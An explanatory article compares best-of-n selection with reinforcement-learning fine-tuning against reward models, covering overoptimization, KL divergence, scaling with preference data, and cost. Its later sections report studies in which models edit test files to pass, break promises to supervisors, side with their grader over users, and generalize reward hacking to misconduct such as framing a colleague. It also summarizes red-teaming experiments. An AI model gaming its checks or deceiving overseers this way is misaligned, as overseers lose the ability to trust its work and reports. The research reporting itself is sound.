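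The methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but later peaked at a higher gold reward. An operator who pushes best-of-n to a fine-tuned model's proxy score should therefore expect roughly as much overoptimization, at least in a similar setting.

Gao and colleagues also tested the usual remedy, a penalty on KL divergence during training. The penalty made the model settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without it, so stopping an unpenalized run early would have achieved the same gold reward. The proxy reward at a given divergence was higher with the penalty, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have believed that the penalty had improved the model. Gao and colleagues caution that this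 result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Why KL divergence cannot rank the methods

From these results, Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of optimization within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal.

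As OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law puts it, "not all nats are equal." Suppose training makes a model open every answer with a phrase it previously used once in 1,000 answers, and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-1,000 can produce, yet the answers are no better or worse than before. But 3.17 nats are enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to 27% if the method changes the model's outputs only to make that harm more likely.

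KL divergence and proxy reward together do not determine the true reward. Suppose both rewards follow standard normal distributions under the fixed model, with a correlation of 0.5, because longer answers score higher and tend to be more informative. Best-of-1,000 raises the average proxy reward by 3.24. The selected answers are also more informative than average, so the true reward rises by half as much, 1.62. Training could instead teach the model to pad every answer until its proxy reward is 3.24 higher, leaving the true reward unchanged. The smallest KL divergence that allows this is 7.0 nats, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Selection keeps the fixed model's link between length and information because it only chooses among answers the model already writes, while training changes the weights and can break that link.

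This worst case did not occur in the experiment. Some padding would produce the larger early gap between proxy and gold reward under reinforcement learning, but it would not produce the higher peak later on.

The argument that best-of-n is safer because its divergence is small therefore fails. Its divergence is small at a given proxy score mostly because best-of-n gets almost the highest score possible at that divergence, including by favoring responses that the scorer overrates. The limit on the likelihood ratio is a better argument. Best-of-64 cannot make any kind of response more than 64 times as likely, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit, whatever its average divergence. Best-of-n is also safer because it is weaker. Few operators have the compute to draw enough samples to optimize against a good scorer far past the point where true quality peaks.

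### Results with human judges

In tests of WebGPT, a web-browsing system from 2021, human judges preferred best-of-64 answers chosen by a reward model to the unselected model's answers 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning against the same reward model only 58% of the time over the same baseline.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons:

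- Best-of-64 used much more computation per answer.
- Web searches are unpredictable, and 64 attempts could visit many more sites and judge what they had found afterward.
- The reward model's training data came mainly from the unselected model and from best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on what reinforcement learning produced.
- Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, and best-of-n does not.

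Applying best-of-n to the fine-tuned model added little over best-of-n alone, because reinforcement learning had made the model's samples less varied and so left less to choose from. Tuning the starting model's training length and temperature closed much of the initial gap between it and the fine-tuned model.

A few months later, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported the opposite ordering. Its "online" models, which were trained against reward models that the team kept updating with new human comparisons, did about as well as best-of-64 or better. The paper calls this a very rough comparison because the two sets of models came from different stages of the project and used different data.

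Fresh comparisons address the third problem on the WebGPT list, since the scorer gets to see the kind of output that training now produces. Gao and colleagues estimate how much this could help. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new scorer for each, and if α and β stay the same throughout, their formula gives

R = d·(α − β·log d + β·log k).

The extra gain is β·d·log k. In the invented example, four rounds would add about 1.9 at the old peak, more than the original gain of 1.34. Gao and colleagues did not test this and expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

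### How far the scorer's data can carry either method

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the scorer and K is the KL budget in nats. The formula combines two limits, which they prove for true rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

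1. As in Mroueh's bound, a policy within K nats of the fixed model can raise the average reward by at most σ·√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the data say something about roughly 2pM candidates. The best of that many normal draws is at most about σ·√(2·log(2pM)) above average.

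The smaller limit applies, so a budget well above log(pM) brings no further improvement and allows overoptimization. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, log(2pM) is 8.7 nats, roughly the divergence of best-of-16,000. Multiplying the number of comparisons by ten raises this limit by 2.3 nats, and multiplying n by ten raises the divergence of best-of-n by about the same amount. So n should grow at most in proportion to the amount of preference data. It may have to grow more slowly, because the gain that the paper proves achievable depends on √M instead of M.

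Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to produce the gold labels and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then drew 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward over all the values of n they tried. The peak gain was close to linear in √(log M). With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The pattern held with a slightly looser fit when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

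A linear fit in log M explained 99.0% in the same case, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than √(log M). The two functions have almost the same shape over this range of M. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better by a small but statistically significant margin. The experiment is strong evidence that returns to preference data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

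The law held equally well for exponential tilting, which Aouad and colleagues describe as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But they reweighted the same 8,192 responses per prompt instead of training a policy, so the tilted distribution contained only responses that best-of-8,192 could also have found. The agreement shows that two ways of choosing from a fixed pool behave alike. It is still unknown whether the law holds for a model whose weights change, and the paper lists policy training as future work.

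### Moving the distribution that the samples come from

Fine-tuning changes the distribution that responses are drawn from, so repeated rounds of selection can move a model further than best-of-n could in practice. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model until it reproduces its own best-of-16 outputs exactly, then does the same with the new model. The second model behaves like best-of-256 from the original, because it reproduces the best of 16 responses that are each the best of 16. After 11 rounds, the model behaves like best-of-16¹¹ and is 29.5 nats from the original, though each round took only 16 draws per prompt. Because the number of draws needed to move K nats by selection grows as e^K, matching this model by selecting from the original's responses would take more than 10¹³ draws for every answer.

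This is an idealized version of the training recipe that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls rejection sampling. According to the textbook, the recipe is among the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning, and the Llama 2 chat models relied on it. Real training generalizes from the winners on some prompts to all prompts rather than copying the winners exactly, which is why a modest number of samples can move the model so far.

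Scorer errors compound in the same way. Suppose again that a model gives an odd, worthless response once in 1,000 draws, and that the scorer always ranks it first. Best-of-16 returns that response 1.6% of the time. If the developer trains the model on the winning responses and repeats the process with the same scorer, the rate rises to 23% after the second round and 98% after the third. Someone checking outputs by hand could easily miss the problem after the first round, but would see it in almost every output after the third.

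Reinforcement learning works in smaller steps, but it too samples from a model that has already shifted toward responses the scorer rates highly. This lets it find excellent responses far beyond the reach of selection, but also scorer errors that tests on the original model's outputs could not have revealed.

### What training can teach besides better answers

Fine-tuning changes a model's behavior on every prompt, including prompts the scorer never rated. A model that has learned to score well may have learned either the intended task or how to work out what the scorer rewards. These two outcomes look the same during training whenever the scorer rewards the right thing.

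Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test whether a model follows its grader (the automated process that scores it) over its users. They train two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One set states that the grader rewards one coding style and that users prefer another, and the other set reverses the two. If each copy then writes code in the style it was told the grader rewards, the model is following the grader over the users. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most tests, though it often failed for the model trained to please users.

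They applied it to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run that produced OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew as the run progressed, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

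A second test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. The model could then complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards task completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the left-hand column shows its ordinary behavior more than an effect of the documents. Its honesty in the right-hand column depended on the grader. The two checkpoints differed similarly on a separate task in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

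Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents mentioned none of the exploits, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than those specific exploits.

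The o3 result comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a negative result on another model would be hard to interpret. Still, the growth over the run is direct evidence that optimizing a model against graders can make it more responsive to graders in general.

It is less clear how often training on an exploitable scorer leads to wider misconduct. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in Anthropic's coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. Reinforcement learning produced cheating in most of their runs, but misbehavior elsewhere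 was inconsistent. Among the runs that taught the cheats through documents alone, the worst produced a model that framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but its rates of misbehavior on the other tests they list were between 2.5% and 5.5%. Some models also became more misaligned after training on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning, so it is harder to tell how much the training against the scorer contributed.

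Other experiments support Anthropic's findings. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Taylor, Chua and colleagues, in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on examples of harmless cheating, without reinforcement learning. The models then cheated in new ways and in some cases misbehaved more broadly. Their result is relevant to fine-tuning on the top-scored samples from best-of-n, because if some of those samples fool the scorer, they serve as demonstrations of how to fool it.

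Best-of-n used only at runtime carries none of this risk. A flawed scorer may select a bad answer to one prompt, but this doesn't change the model's weights. If earlier training gave the model a tendency to optimize for a grader's approval, selection will neither remove that tendency nor strengthen it in the weights.

### Harmlessness under attack

A model that learns nothing from selection also keeps none of its benefits when selection is off. An early experiment at Anthropic shows both sides. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 people to provoke harmful answers from models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They compared four versions of each size:

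- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior
- that prompted model with selection, which drew 16 responses and showed the attacker the two that a preference model rated least harmful
- a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning against the same preference model

By the attackers' ratings, the version with selection was the hardest to attack. By the preference model's scores, larger fine-tuned models were harder to attack, and at 52 billion parameters they scored the same as the version with selection. The other versions showed no such trend with size.

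The tie at the largest size is weaker evidence than it looks, because the preference model that measured harmlessness was also the scorer that both methods optimized. The attackers' ratings are more independent, but people who reviewed the same conversations agreed only modestly on whether an attack had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues also observed that the selected responses tended to be harmless because they were evasive. Selection will favor non-answers if the scorer rates them as safe, and the attack ratings did not measure the lost helpfulness.

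Without its selection layer, the third version is the same as the second, which the attackers found no harder to break than the plain model. The layer therefore provided all of the measured protection. Anyone who obtained the weights, or reached the model through a route that skipped the scorer, would have faced a system with almost no defense, whereas the fine-tuned model would have kept the effects of its training.

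### An illustrative break-even

Ganguli and colleagues expected selection and reinforcement learning to behave similarly and to differ mainly in when the cost falls. If training costs T and one response costs c, best-of-n costs (n − 1)·c more per query than a fine-tuned model that answers once. The two approaches cost the same after

T / ((n − 1)·c) queries.

In a hypothetical example, each response costs $0.001 and fine-tuning costs $30,000. Best-of-n with n = 16 adds $0.015 per query for the 15 extra responses, which reaches $30,000 at 2 million queries. Fine-tuning is cheaper only above that volume.

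| n | Extra cost per query | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.003 | 10 million queries |
| 16 | $0.015 | 2 million queries |
| 64 | $0.063 | about 476,000 queries |

The calculation leaves out the cost of building the scorer, which both methods need, and of running it. If scoring a response costs another $0.0002, the break-even point for n = 16 falls to about 1.6 million queries. The calculation also assumes that the two systems answer equally well, which was not true of WebGPT, and that training is a one-time expense. If a team has to retrain every month because it keeps finding errors in its scorer, training is cheaper only above 2 million queries a month.
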